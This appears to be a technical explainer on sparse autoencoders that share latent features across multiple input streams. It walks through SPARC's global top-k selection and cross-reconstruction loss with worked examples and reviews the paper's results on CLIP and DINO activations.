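# Enforcing shared latent features across multiple inputs in sparse autoencoders

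## What are sparse autoencoders, and why do they give the same content different latents?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a short list of active components. Researchers train them because the components often correspond to something a person can name, such as cats, percent signs or citations of court cases, whereas the raw numbers inside the larger network seldom do. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

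The same content can come in more than one form. Two image models may process the same photograph, or one model may process a photograph and its caption. An autoencoder will find components in each case, but the component for "cat" in one usually has a different number from the component for "cat" in the other, and sometimes there is no counterpart. Several groups have built autoencoders that make the numbering agree.

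### From activations to a code

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called its activation vector. Individual numbers are mostly uninformative because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are based on a working assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, that the vector is a sum of a few directions, each representing one concept, and that there are many more possible concepts than numbers in the vector.

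The autoencoder is trained to recover that sum. Its input is an activation vector x with d numbers, and it has n latents, where n is usually several times larger than d. The version that *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) made standard works in three steps.

h = E(x − b)

z = TopK(h)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E has one row per latent. Each entry of h, a pre-activation, measures how well x (minus an offset b, which training also sets) matches that latent's row. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, pre-activations of (0.2, 3.1, −0.5, 1.4) become the code (0, 3.1, 0, 1.4), and the support of that code, the set of latents that are not zero, is latents 2 and 4. The decoder matrix D has one column per latent, the latent's decoder direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the k chosen columns, each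 multiplied by its latent's value, plus the offset. Training adjusts E, D and b to make the reconstruction error small on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

This loss doesn't measure whether latents correspond to concepts. Because each input can use only k directions, researchers hope the most efficient ones will be meaningful and recur in the data, but this isn't guaranteed. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction, but it would be of no interest.

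Two other ways to get sparsity reappear in later methods. The older one drops TopK, sets negative pre-activations to zero, and adds an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to a coefficient λ times the sum of the latent values. The penalty drives most latents to zero but also shrinks the ones that remain, and λ needs tuning to reach a given sparsity. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) explains that the usual recipe fixes every decoder direction at length one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making z smaller and D larger.

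Bussmann and colleagues introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest latent activations across a batch of n samples, whereas TopK keeps the k largest in each sample. A simple input can then use one latent and a complicated one more than eighty, while the average stays at k. A single input at test time has no batch, so BatchTopK instead keeps the activations above a fixed threshold estimated during training.

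Whatever the rule, some latents never activate on the data examined, and these are called dead. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead. They reduced this to 7%, in an autoencoder with 16 million latents, by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. When several kinds of input share one set of latents, a latent can be dead for one kind and alive for another.

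### One cat, three streams

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. For example, a photograph of a cat on a sofa and the caption "a cat on a sofa" should receive similar vectors. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes the training set of 400 million image–text pairs. DINO is a family of image models that learn from pictures without any text. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues introduced its second version in *DINOv2* (2023).

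Three activation vectors now represent the cat. One comes from CLIP's image encoder, one from DINO, and one from CLIP's text encoder, which has processed only the caption. Each source is a stream. Paired data is a collection of samples where, for each sample, every stream has activations of the same content. These terms follow *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025), which uses the same three streams. Its CLIP vectors have 768 numbers and its DINO vectors have 1,024, so one encoder matrix cannot take both.

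### Why latent 279 means nothing elsewhere

In the trained SPARC system, latent 279 represents cats. It responds to the region around the cat in the image and, in the caption, most strongly to the word "cat". This agreement comes from joint training. Ordinary autoencoders trained separately on each stream would number their latents independently, so latent 279 in one could represent something unrelated to latent 279 in another.

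Part of the reason is simply that the order of the latents is arbitrary. Swapping rows 279 and 5 of the encoder matrix, and columns 279 and 5 of the decoder matrix, swaps the two pre-activations. TopK still keeps the same values and the decoder adds up the same directions, so the reconstruction is identical. The loss is therefore the same for all n! orderings of n latents, and the ordering a training run produces depends on its random starting weights.

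Autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different latents, not just the same latents in a different order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then matched the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On the small language model Pythia 160M, 42% of about 32,000 latents were shared. On Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 were. Many of the unmatched latents had good descriptions, so they were not simply noise. Paulo and Belrose attribute the result to the loss, which is non-convex and has many local optima, so training can settle on quite different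 sets of directions.

Later work suggests this problem is less severe for the most strongly used latents. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su et al., 2025) compared five autoencoders of 4,096 latents each, trained with different seeds on SigLIP2, a relative of CLIP. After the best matching between latents, the average similarity was only 0.16 overall, but 0.92 among the 512 most strongly used latents, which account for about 99% of all activation.

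Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and found that an average latent reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the results are only loosely comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and smaller autoencoders, and matched latents by decoder direction alone. The latents that did not reappear contributed little to reconstruction, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed.

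All these experiments hold the network and the data fixed. A mismatch between an autoencoder for DINO and one for CLIP therefore has at least two causes, ordinary variation between runs and actual differences between the networks. A raw count of unmatched latents does not show how much of the mismatch comes from each.

### The modality split

CLIP seems to avoid this problem. Its image and text vectors have the same length and lie in the same space, so a single autoencoder can process both with the same encoder and decoder matrices. Latent 279 is then the same latent for the photograph and the caption, and one would expect both to activate it.

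Images and text mostly activate different latents. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained BatchTopK autoencoders on the pooled image and text vectors from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They gave each latent a modality score, which is its average value on images divided by the sum of its average values on images and on text. A latent scores 1 if it fires only for images, 0 if it fires only for text, and one half if its average value is the same for both. On all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, with a smaller group in the middle. When latents were weighted by how strongly they activate, those that fire for only images or only text accounted for almost all the weight.

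A latent that fires only for images could stand for something captions never mention, such as a quality of the light. Such a private feature is not a problem, but many image-only latents have counterparts for text. Papadimitriou and colleagues found pairs of latents, one for images and one for text, that activate on matching photographs and captions and have similar decoder directions. The matches are not always one-to-one. An image latent for surfboards, for example, is linked to a cluster of caption latents. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the modality split by the concept rather than the latent, as one concept activating different latents depending on the modality.

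*Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) defines the split formally and more strictly, so that no image's code shares an active latent with any text's code. The paper lists several other groups that have observed many single-modality latents. Real autoencoders don't meet this strict definition, because some latents fall in the middle of the scale, so the split is better described as a strong tendency.

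Whether images and text get different latents for the same content may also depend on where in a model one looks. The evidence above comes from embeddings, the vectors that encoders produce to summarize a whole image or caption. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained autoencoders inside Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that processes image patches and words through the same layers. They report that images and text there use overlapping sets of latents, and that some latents respond to both a visual region and related text. In CLIP-like models, the cause of the split is that training on reconstruction error alone does not favor merging two cat latents if images and captions encode cats along different directions.

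### Three meanings of "shared"

Researchers trying to fix this say they want shared latents, but "shared" can mean three things. Two streams can have the same support, meaning that the same latents are active in both. They can have the same latent values, so their codes are identical. Or a latent can have the same decoder direction in both streams, so it adds a vector in that direction to either reconstruction.

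Even an autoencoder with two latents can separate image and text activations. Suppose both kinds of activation have two coordinates and up to two latents may be active. The table gives the codes for one photograph and its caption.

| What the streams share | Image code | Text code | Decoder directions of latents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | Image: (1, 0) and (0, 1). Text: (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) |
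| Values, and so support | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | Image: (1, 0) and (0, 1). Text: (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Decoder directions only | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | Both streams: (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) |

Equal codes have the same active latents, so sharing values implies sharing support. No other implication holds among sharing support, values and decoder directions. When the streams share only support, both latents are active in both streams, but latent 1 dominates in the image and latent 2 in the text. When they share values but not directions, the code (3, 1) decodes to (3, 1) for the image and (1.8, 2.6) for the text. When they share only the decoder, the two codes have no active latent in common, even though the reconstructions, (3, 0) and (2.4, 1.8), point in fairly similar directions.

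Each row has a real example. SPARC makes its streams use the same support but gives each stream its own values and decoder, because different networks may need different magnitudes on the same latent. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a design in which several vision models share one code but have separate decoders. The last row illustrates the modality split. An ordinary autoencoder trained on CLIP has one decoder, so every latent has the same direction for images and text, but this does not make a photograph and its caption activate the same latents. Streams of different lengths, such as CLIP and DINO, cannot have equal directions, since a vector of 768 numbers cannot equal one of 1,024.

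Which property matters depends on what the latents are for. One use is comparing models, for instance to find out whether networks with different training learn the same concepts, or how strongly each responds to a given concept. This requires a common set of latents, but forcing their values to be equal would erase the differences in strength being measured. Another use is saving work. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues want an expert to be able to interpret a latent once instead of separately for every model. None of the three properties is enough for this, because two streams can activate the same latent for different reasons.

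Search and editing across modalities use the codes most directly. To edit, one might raise the cat latent in a text's code and expect a cat in the resulting image, but this fails if a different latent represents cats in images. To search for a picture by its caption, one can multiply the two codes latent by latent and add up the products. Only latents active in both codes contribute to the sum, so under a complete modality split, where no latent is active for both text and images, the sum is zero for every picture, including the one that matches the caption.

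## How does global top-k selection make every input use the same latents?

Ordinary TopK, or local top-k, keeps the k largest pre-activations in each stream separately, so a caption and its picture can activate different latents. Global top-k instead sums each latent's pre-activations across all streams, selects the k latents with the largest sums, and discards the rest in every stream. This rule is the core of SPARC, which Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

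### The steps

For each sample of paired data, stream s supplies an activation vector xₛ. The vectors can have different lengths, so every stream has its own encoder matrix Eₛ and decoder matrix Dₛ. All the encoders output the same number of pre-activations, n, so they can be added up. In the main experiments, n is 8,192 and k is 64, so each sample uses less than 1% of the latents.

hₛ = Eₛ(xₛ − bₛ) + cₛ

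H = Σₛ hₛ

I = the indices of the k largest entries of H

zₛ[j] = max(0, hₛ[j]) if j is in I, and 0 otherwise

x̂ₛ = Dₛzₛ + bₛ

The first and last lines are the ordinary autoencoder, apart from cₛ, a second offset with one number per latent. The middle three lines are new. H holds the sums, I is the one set of latents that all streams must use, and zₛ is the code of stream s. The operation max(0, ·), called ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. In pseudocode:

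```
for each stream s:
    h[s] = E[s] @ (x[s] - b[s]) + c[s]

total  = sum of h[s] over all streams
chosen = indices of the k largest entries of total

for each stream s:
    z[s] = vector of n zeros
    for j in chosen:
        z[s][j] = max(0, h[s][j])
    xhat[s] = D[s] @ z[s] + b[s]
```

Local top-k would compute `chosen` separately for each stream from h[s]. Unless the loss had another term to connect the streams, the program would then train several unrelated autoencoders side by side.

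The shared choice matters because latents are numbered arbitrarily. With M separate autoencoders, renumbering each one independently doesn't change the loss, so there are (n!)^M equivalent arrangements. Under global top-k, swapping latents 279 and 5 in the text stream alone changes the sums, which may change the latents that every stream must use. Only a renumbering that is the same in all streams is sure to preserve the loss, so the order is still arbitrary but the streams now share it.

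Training probably reaches a common order through feedback. The weights start out random, so a photograph of a cat and its caption give some latent a large sum by chance. Training then adjusts that latent in every stream to help reconstruct this sample. The next sample about a cat is likely to raise the same latent's pre-activation in all the streams, so the latent is more likely to be selected again.

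### Why the values differ

The streams share the set I of active latents, but each stream's values come from its own pre-activations, so a latent can be strong in one stream and weak in another. For example, a cat may fill most of a photograph while the caption lists it among six other objects. Even with the same active latents, the best value for each one depends on the vector being reconstructed, and the photograph and the caption have different vectors.

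Separate latent values for each stream matter more because SPARC's decoder can't compensate for a difference in scale between streams. SPARC starts every decoder direction at length one and removes the part of each gradient that would change its length. If DINO's activation vectors were ten times as long as CLIP's, DINO's latent values would have to be about ten times as large, so a single value wouldn't work for both.

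### A worked example

Suppose there are six latents, k is 2, and the streams are a photograph and its caption. The table shows the pre-activations and their sums, first unscaled and then with the caption's pre-activations multiplied by five.

| Latent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Text | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
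| Sum | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Text × 5 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | −3.0 |
| Image + text × 5 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 0.7 | 7.1 | −2.0 |

Local top-k keeps latents 1 and 3 for the image and latents 2 and 3 for the text. Latents 3 and 1 have the two largest sums, so global top-k keeps them in both streams. The image code is (3.0, 0, 2.0, 0, 0, 0), the same as under local top-k. The text code is (0.4, 0, 1.8, 0, 0, 0), which no longer includes latent 2, the strongest latent for the text.

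This loss can be large. If the text's decoder directions were at right angles to each other, the squared length of its reconstruction, leaving out the offset, would be 2.6² + 1.8² = 10.0 under local top-k and 0.4² + 1.8² = 3.4 under global top-k. Latent 2 might represent something that the image stream currently assigns to latent 1, in which case training can fix the problem by moving both streams to one latent. But if latent 2 represents something the photograph does not show, training cannot fix the problem this way, because the image has no matching feature.

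### When one stream dominates the sum

Multiplying the text's pre-activations by five doesn't change which latents local top-k selects, because their order stays the same, but it does change the global selection. Latents 2 and 3 now have the largest sums, so the image loses its strongest latent. Its code changes from (3.0, 0, 2.0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0.5, 2.0, 0, 0, 0).

Only the scale of the caption's numbers has changed, yet the text now determines what the image code contains. SPARC's published equations add the raw pre-activations without first putting the streams on a common scale. Its reconstruction loss corrects for scale by dividing each stream's squared error by the squared length of that stream's vector, but this happens after the selection. Because the decoder directions have length one, a stream with longer activation vectors tends to need larger latent values, which come from larger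 pre-activations.

The streams are likely to differ in scale in practice. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also trained a version with ten streams, in which the text model E5 supplies normalized vectors, while the image model Swin supplies its pooled output, for which they list no normalization. A simple remedy would be to divide each stream's pre-activations by their typical size before adding them, though this would treat all streams as equally important.

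The number of streams of each kind also affects which latents are selected. In the three-stream version, DINO and CLIP's image encoder process the photograph and CLIP's text encoder processes the caption, so two of the three terms in every sum come from the image. Even if all pre-activations had the same scale, a latent that both image models activate moderately could displace one that the text activates strongly.

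### A latent can be in the chosen set and still be inactive

Now suppose the values are the original ones, except that latent 1 has a pre-activation of 4.0 for the image and −0.3 for the text. Its sum is 3.7, still more than latent 2's 3.1, so latents 1 and 3 are again selected. The image code becomes (4.0, 0, 2.0, 0, 0, 0). ReLU turns −0.3 into zero, so the text code is (0, 0, 1.8, 0, 0, 0).

The supports are now different, {1, 3} for the image and {3} for the text. The text has only one active latent, although the rule allowed two and latent 2 had a strong pre-activation. So global top-k guarantees that all streams select from the same k latents, but their supports match exactly only if every chosen latent has a positive pre-activation in every stream. The description of SPARC as "ensuring all input streams activate identical latent dimensions" is slightly too strong.

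Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' counts include a small example of this. When they trained with global top-k and nothing else to align the streams, 0.2% of the 8,192 latents, or about 16, were active in two of the three streams and dead in the third. Global top-k must have selected these latents at times, so ReLU probably zeroed them in the third stream. That stream was apparently text, where 1.8% of latents were dead, compared with 1.6% in each image stream.

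The 0.2% figure includes only latents that never activate in one stream on any sample. A latent that activates for both the photograph and the caption on one sample, but only for the photograph on a thousand others, counts as alive in both streams. The counts therefore don't show how often the supports differ on individual samples, which could be much more than 0.2% of the time.

### Rebuilding one stream from another

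Sharing the index set does not constrain the latents' values. Suppose the sums select latent 279 for most pictures of cats, mainly because of large image pre-activations. The text encoder has to use latent 279 on those samples, but it could use the latent to encode whatever helps reconstruct the captions, such as their length. The same latent would then be active in both streams but carry different information in each.

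SPARC's second component discourages this. Cross-reconstruction takes the code of one stream and passes it through the decoder of another, and the loss measures how far the result is from the second stream's activations. For a code from stream s and a target stream t, the reconstruction is

x̂ₛₜ = Dₜzₛ + bₜ

The error is the squared distance from the target divided by the target's squared length, N(x, x̂) = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖². The main loss adds up the ordinary reconstruction errors and the errors for every ordered pair of different streams:

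L = Σₛ N(xₛ, x̂ₛ) + λ Σₛ≠ₜ N(xₜ, x̂ₛₜ)

The two-latent example from the comparison of supports, values and directions shows what the second sum adds. The image code was (3, 1) and the text code was (1, 2), so they had the same support. If the activations equal the two reconstructions from that example, both ordinary reconstruction errors are zero. Passing the text code through the image decoder gives (1, 2), while the target is (3, 1). The squared distance is 5 and the target's squared length is 10, so the error is 0.5. Passing the image code through the text decoder gives (1.8, 2.6), while the target is (−0.4, 2.2), and the error is 1.0. The cross-reconstruction loss is therefore 1.5, even though the supports already match and global top-k has nothing to correct.

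A little algebra shows what this loss penalizes in general. Since both reconstructions of stream t use the same decoder,

x̂ₛₜ = x̂ₜ + Dₜ(zₛ − zₜ)

If stream t reconstructs itself perfectly, the cross-reconstruction error is the squared length of Dₜ(zₛ − zₜ) divided by the squared length of the target. It is zero if the two codes are equal or if the decoder maps their difference to zero. The loss therefore pushes the streams toward equal values, although SPARC's design lets them have different ones. When the loss's weight λ is 0, the streams share only the choice of latents. As λ grows, the loss pushes their codes harder toward a single code, which *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* uses from the start.

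Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues chose λ = 1 after training a smaller version with 4,096 latents at a range of λ values. Cross-reconstruction improved quickly until λ reached about 1 and then leveled off, while the streams' reconstruction of their own activations kept getting worse.

A value of λ that works well for three streams may not suit ten. With M streams, the loss has M ordinary terms and M(M − 1) cross-reconstruction terms, so three streams give 3 and 6, while ten give 10 and 90. If λ stays at 1 as streams are added, cross-reconstruction makes up a growing share of the loss. Dividing the cross-reconstruction sum by M − 1 would keep the balance constant.

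The shared index set also affects cross-reconstruction, because the image helps choose the latents in the text code that has to rebuild the image's activations. In the worked example, the caption by itself would have used latents 2 and 3, but with the photograph present it uses 1 and 3. Latent 1 being active therefore provides information about the photograph. This information may explain some of the success of cross-reconstruction under global top-k, so a low error doesn't prove that a caption by itself could predict the image's activations.

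The loss also cannot always correct the mismatches that ReLU causes. When a text pre-activation is negative, such as −0.3, ReLU outputs zero even if the pre-activation changes slightly, so the gradient through that latent is zero for that sample. Any correction has to come from other samples where the text pre-activation is positive. There were evidently enough of these to remove the most extreme cases, since with λ = 1 the share of latents active in only some streams fell from 0.2% to zero.

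### Dead latents

The sums can also leave some latents unused in every stream. SPARC treats a latent as dead if its activation frequency stays below one in a thousand for more than 1,000 consecutive training steps, and it uses two countermeasures. One is to give the latent new random weights. The other is the auxiliary loss from the standard TopK autoencoder, computed for each stream from its own reconstruction error:

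eₛ = xₛ − x̂ₛ

L_aux = ‖eₛ − êₛ‖²

Here êₛ is a reconstruction of the error eₛ from the 64 dead latents with the largest pre-activations. This term has a weight of 1/32 in the total loss, small enough that ordinary reconstruction remains the main aim.

Global top-k changes what the dead latents have to learn. The error eₛ comes from a reconstruction with the shared index set, so it includes anything that a stream lost because the other streams' pre-activations outweighed its own. In the worked example, the text's error would contain most of what latent 2 represents. A dead latent could learn to represent that, but it would only be useful afterwards if its pre-activations summed to enough to enter the chosen set, and the image would again contribute little to that sum.

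### What training costs

For each batch, SPARC runs every stream through its encoder once and every code through every decoder. With M streams, that makes M encoder passes and M² decoder passes. M of the decoder passes are ordinary reconstructions, and the rest are cross-reconstructions. Three streams need 9 decoder passes, and ten need 100. Adding the pre-activations and picking the largest sums takes very little compute by comparison. Nearly all the extra compute comes from the cross-reconstruction loss, and without it M decoder passes would be enough.

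*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* uses less compute per step than SPARC. At each step it picks one model at random, encodes only that model's activations, and decodes the result for all M models, which takes one encoder pass and M decoder passes. For ten streams, this is 11 passes, compared with 110 for SPARC.

Training takes little time in absolute terms. On a single H100 graphics processor, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained the three-stream version for 50 passes through the data in under 25 minutes, and the ten-stream version in about two hours. These times exclude running the photographs and captions through CLIP, DINO and the other networks, which has to happen once beforehand. Shuffling whole batches instead of individual samples made reading the stored activations more efficient and cut the time for one pass through the data from hours to minutes.

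The quadratic growth would become a problem with dozens of streams, for instance with many layers of many models. The count treats every decoder pass as a full matrix multiplication, but at most 64 of the 8,192 decoder directions contribute to any reconstruction, so skipping the others could reduce the computation. Computing the cross-reconstruction loss on a random selection of pairs at each step could also reduce it.

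### The rule is older than sparse autoencoders

Signal processing had a closely related method to global top-k twenty years earlier. In *Algorithms for Simultaneous Sparse Approximation Part I*, Tropp, Gilbert and Strauss (2005) sought to approximate several noisy recordings of the same underlying signal using one small set of elementary signals, called atoms. Each recording could combine the atoms in its own proportions. An atom corresponds to a decoder direction, and the proportions correspond to latent values.

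Their algorithm, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the atoms one at a time. The residuals r₁, …, r_K are the parts of the recordings still to be explained, so they start as the full recordings. The algorithm then repeats two steps.

1. For every atom φ, add up the absolute correlations with all the residuals, |⟨r₁, φ⟩| + … + |⟨r_K, φ⟩|, and select the atom with the largest total.
2. Find the best approximation of each recording that uses only the atoms selected so far, and subtract it from the recording to get the new residual.

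The sum in step 1 has the same role as H in SPARC. Tropp and colleagues explain that the sum favors an atom that accounts for a lot of every recording. They warn that this works best if the same atoms suit all the recordings, and that a different selection rule may be better if they don't.

Their experiments cover both situations. In one, each pair of signals, 128 numbers long, mixed the same core set of atoms from a 256-atom dictionary in different random proportions. The algorithm typically found most of the core set even when the set contained 90 atoms. In another, each signal had its own T randomly chosen atoms, but the algorithm could pick only T in total. Every atom it picked was in at least one signal, and all the remaining error came from the atoms the limit excluded. The text lost latent 2 for the same reason. When the streams have little in common, a shared limit of k forces them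 to divide k latents among themselves.

Matching pursuit, the older algorithm, has two advantages over SPARC. First, it adds the absolute values of correlations, so a strongly negative correlation counts as evidence that an atom is useful. SPARC adds signed numbers, so a negative pre-activation in one stream can cancel a positive one in another. Second, matching pursuit updates the residuals after each choice, so selecting one of two nearly identical atoms removes most of the reason to select the other. SPARC picks all k latents at once and has to rely on training to avoid such duplicates.

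The third difference is why SPARC can be applied to neural networks. Matching pursuit needs a dictionary chosen in advance, and all signals must have the same length. SPARC learns a separate set of directions for each stream, so the streams' vectors can differ in length. SPARC is also faster to use, since encoding takes one matrix multiplication per stream and no repeated fitting. Both methods share the problem of scale. A recording with five times the amplitude has correlations five times as large, so it will dominate the sum in step 1, as the text did in the worked example.

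### Encoding a photograph without a caption

Training requires paired data, but a user who searches by caption has only the caption. With a single stream, the sum H equals that stream's pre-activations. Global top-k then becomes local top-k, and nothing forces the caption to use the same latents as the picture it describes.

When the photograph and caption in the original worked example are encoded together, both use latents 1 and 3, and the cosine similarity of their codes is 0.72. When they are encoded separately, the photograph keeps latents 1 and 3 and the caption keeps 2 and 3, so they share only latent 3, and the similarity falls to 0.32. Any agreement between inputs encoded separately has to come from what the encoders learned in training.

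Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues test such inputs by searching the Open Images test set with captions they wrote themselves, such as "Black cat", and with photographs from outside the dataset. They do not state how SPARC encodes these queries, but it probably applies local top-k to the query's own stream, because the missing stream has no pre-activations to add.

The test set has both photographs and captions, and it is also unclear from the description whether they encoded each pair together or separately. If they had encoded each pair together, a photograph would have the same chosen latents as its own caption and almost certainly as no other, so the right caption should be easy to find. But SPARC ranked the right caption first for only 3.4% of the Open Images photographs, so they probably encoded the two separately.

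If each encoder selects latents alone at test time, it does something it wasn't trained to do. During training, SPARC sums the text encoder's pre-activations with those of the two image streams before selecting latents. A latent that the text encoder ranks too low can still be selected if the image streams rank it highly, so the training loss does little to correct the text encoder's ranking. When the caption is encoded alone, that latent is missing from its code. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this mismatch by randomly picking one encoder at each training step, so every encoder is trained to select latents by itself. SPARC could get a similar benefit if training sometimes left streams out of the sum.

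## How well does global top-k work, and what does it cost?

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues ran their main tests on Open Images, a collection of photographs with captions and object labels. They used about 1.7 million images for training and 125,000 for testing. The streams were again CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder and DINO, with 8,192 latents and k = 64.

The SPARC paper compares four versions of its model, combining global or local top-k with cross-reconstruction on (λ = 1) or off (λ = 0). The version with local top-k and no cross-reconstruction serves as a control because nothing connects its streams. The paper also trains a universal sparse autoencoder (USAE), which reconstructs all the streams from the code of one, chosen at random at each training step. USAE doesn't force the streams to activate the same latents for the same input. It had the same number of latents, k and learning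 rate as SPARC.

They trained each version once, with the same random seed, so their standard errors describe variation between latents or between tasks. The variation between training runs is unknown.

### Do the streams agree on what a latent represents?

To compare a latent across two streams, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 test images with the largest values of that latent in each stream. They counted the labels on each set of 50 and compared the counts using the generalized Jaccard similarity:

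J = Σ min(a_c, b_c) / Σ max(a_c, b_c)

Here a_c and b_c are the number of times label c appears in the two sets. Suppose the top images for latent 279 have 40 cat labels and 10 dog labels in the image stream, and 30 cat, 5 dog and 15 sofa labels in the text stream. The smaller counts for each label sum to 30 + 5 + 0 = 35 and the larger counts to 40 + 10 + 15 = 65, so J is 35/65, or about 0.54. J ranges from 0 when the sets share no labels to 1 when their counts are identical.

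The table shows the average over all latents and all pairs of streams. USAE scored 0.22.

| | Without cross-reconstruction | With cross-reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Local top-k | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Global top-k | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Most of the gain comes from global top-k, which raises the score by 0.57 without cross-reconstruction and by 0.54 with it. Cross-reconstruction adds less than 0.1, with or without global top-k. If every set had exactly 50 labels, a score of 0.80 would mean that about 44 of them matched, and 0.17 would mean about 14.

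The control scores 0.17 rather than zero because common labels appear in both sets by chance, so unrelated latents would score about 0.17. Part of the gain may also come from the selection rule, which restricts the streams to the same set of latents on every photograph.

### Live and dead latents

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also counted how many latents ever activate in each stream. The last three columns show the share of latents that are dead (never activate) in each stream, whether or not they activate in another.

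| Version | Alive in all streams | Alive in some | Dead in all | Dead in CLIP image | Dead in CLIP text | Dead in DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, with cross-reconstruction | 84.4% | 0.0% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Global, without | 98.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Local, with cross-reconstruction | 43.6% | 56.4% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 45.0% | 2.4% |
| Local, without | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
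| USAE | 45.3% | 51.3% | 3.5% | 31.0% | 39.1% | 9.3% |

The control has slightly more latents alive in all streams than full SPARC, 85.7% against 84.4%, but its Jaccard score is 0.17. A latent can be alive in every stream and still respond to different things in each, so the share of latents alive in all streams does not measure alignment.

Global top-k removes almost all "mixed" latents, those alive in only some streams. But full SPARC has about 1,280 latents that never activate, compared with about 130 when cross-reconstruction is off. The paper's conclusion that the shared space "eliminates dead and mixed neurons" is therefore right only about the mixed ones.

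Cross-reconstruction causes most of these losses under both selection rules. One likely reason is that SPARC fixes every decoder direction at length one. If a latent helps reconstruct the photograph but corresponds to nothing in the caption, it still adds a vector to the caption's reconstruction when the image code passes through the text decoder. Training can avoid this error by using the latent less. Under local top-k, one stream can drop a latent while the others keep it, and the text stream dropped 45% of the latents. Under global top-k, the streams select latents together, so a latent tends to die in all of them.

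The score of 0.80 is an average over all 8,192 latents, including the dead ones, and the standard errors suggest that dead latents score zero, which would lower the average. The standard error is 0.0039 for full SPARC but only 0.0015 for global top-k alone. If 15.6% of the latents scored zero, that alone would produce a standard error of about 0.0038.

On that assumption, the live latents average about 0.95 in full SPARC and 0.75 with global top-k alone. The same correction, counting only pairs of streams where the latent is alive in both, gives 0.43 for local top-k with cross-reconstruction, 0.38 for USAE and 0.18 for the control. Global top-k still makes the largest difference, but cross-reconstruction would matter more than the published averages suggest. It makes the surviving latents agree better across streams, but it also kills others, which lowers those averages.

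### How informative is a single latent?

Agreement between streams is of little use if each latent mixes unrelated concepts, so Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also measured label purity, the share of a latent's top images that have the most common label among them. For the top 10 images, SPARC's average purity was 0.80 for CLIP images and DINO and 0.73 for text. USAE's was 0.60 for CLIP images, 0.64 for DINO and 0.55 for text. Purity fell for both methods as the number of images grew, but at 100 images SPARC's was still higher, at 0.61 to 0.64 compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for USAE.

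These scores depend on the labels. A latent can score well by responding to photographs that mostly contain people, whatever else it responds to, and a latent for something that Open Images doesn't label will score badly. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues named latents after their most common label, and gave more than 500 the name "person" and nearly 300 the name "car". They compared purity only between SPARC and USAE, so the results don't show whether global top-k or cross-reconstruction caused the advantage.

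Their probing experiment does include all four versions, and full SPARC does worst. For each of 432 labels, they built a test with equal numbers of images with and without the label. They then trained a small classifier to predict the label using only whether a single latent was active. They tried the 20 latents most often active on images with the label and kept the best one. The table shows the average loss, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.693.

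| Version | CLIP image | CLIP text | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, with cross-reconstruction | 0.535 | 0.565 | 0.541 |
| Global, without | 0.534 | 0.494 | 0.519 |
| Local, with cross-reconstruction | 0.499 | 0.536 | 0.517 |
| Local, without | 0.524 | 0.490 | 0.527 |
| USAE | 0.637 | 0.647 | 0.649 |

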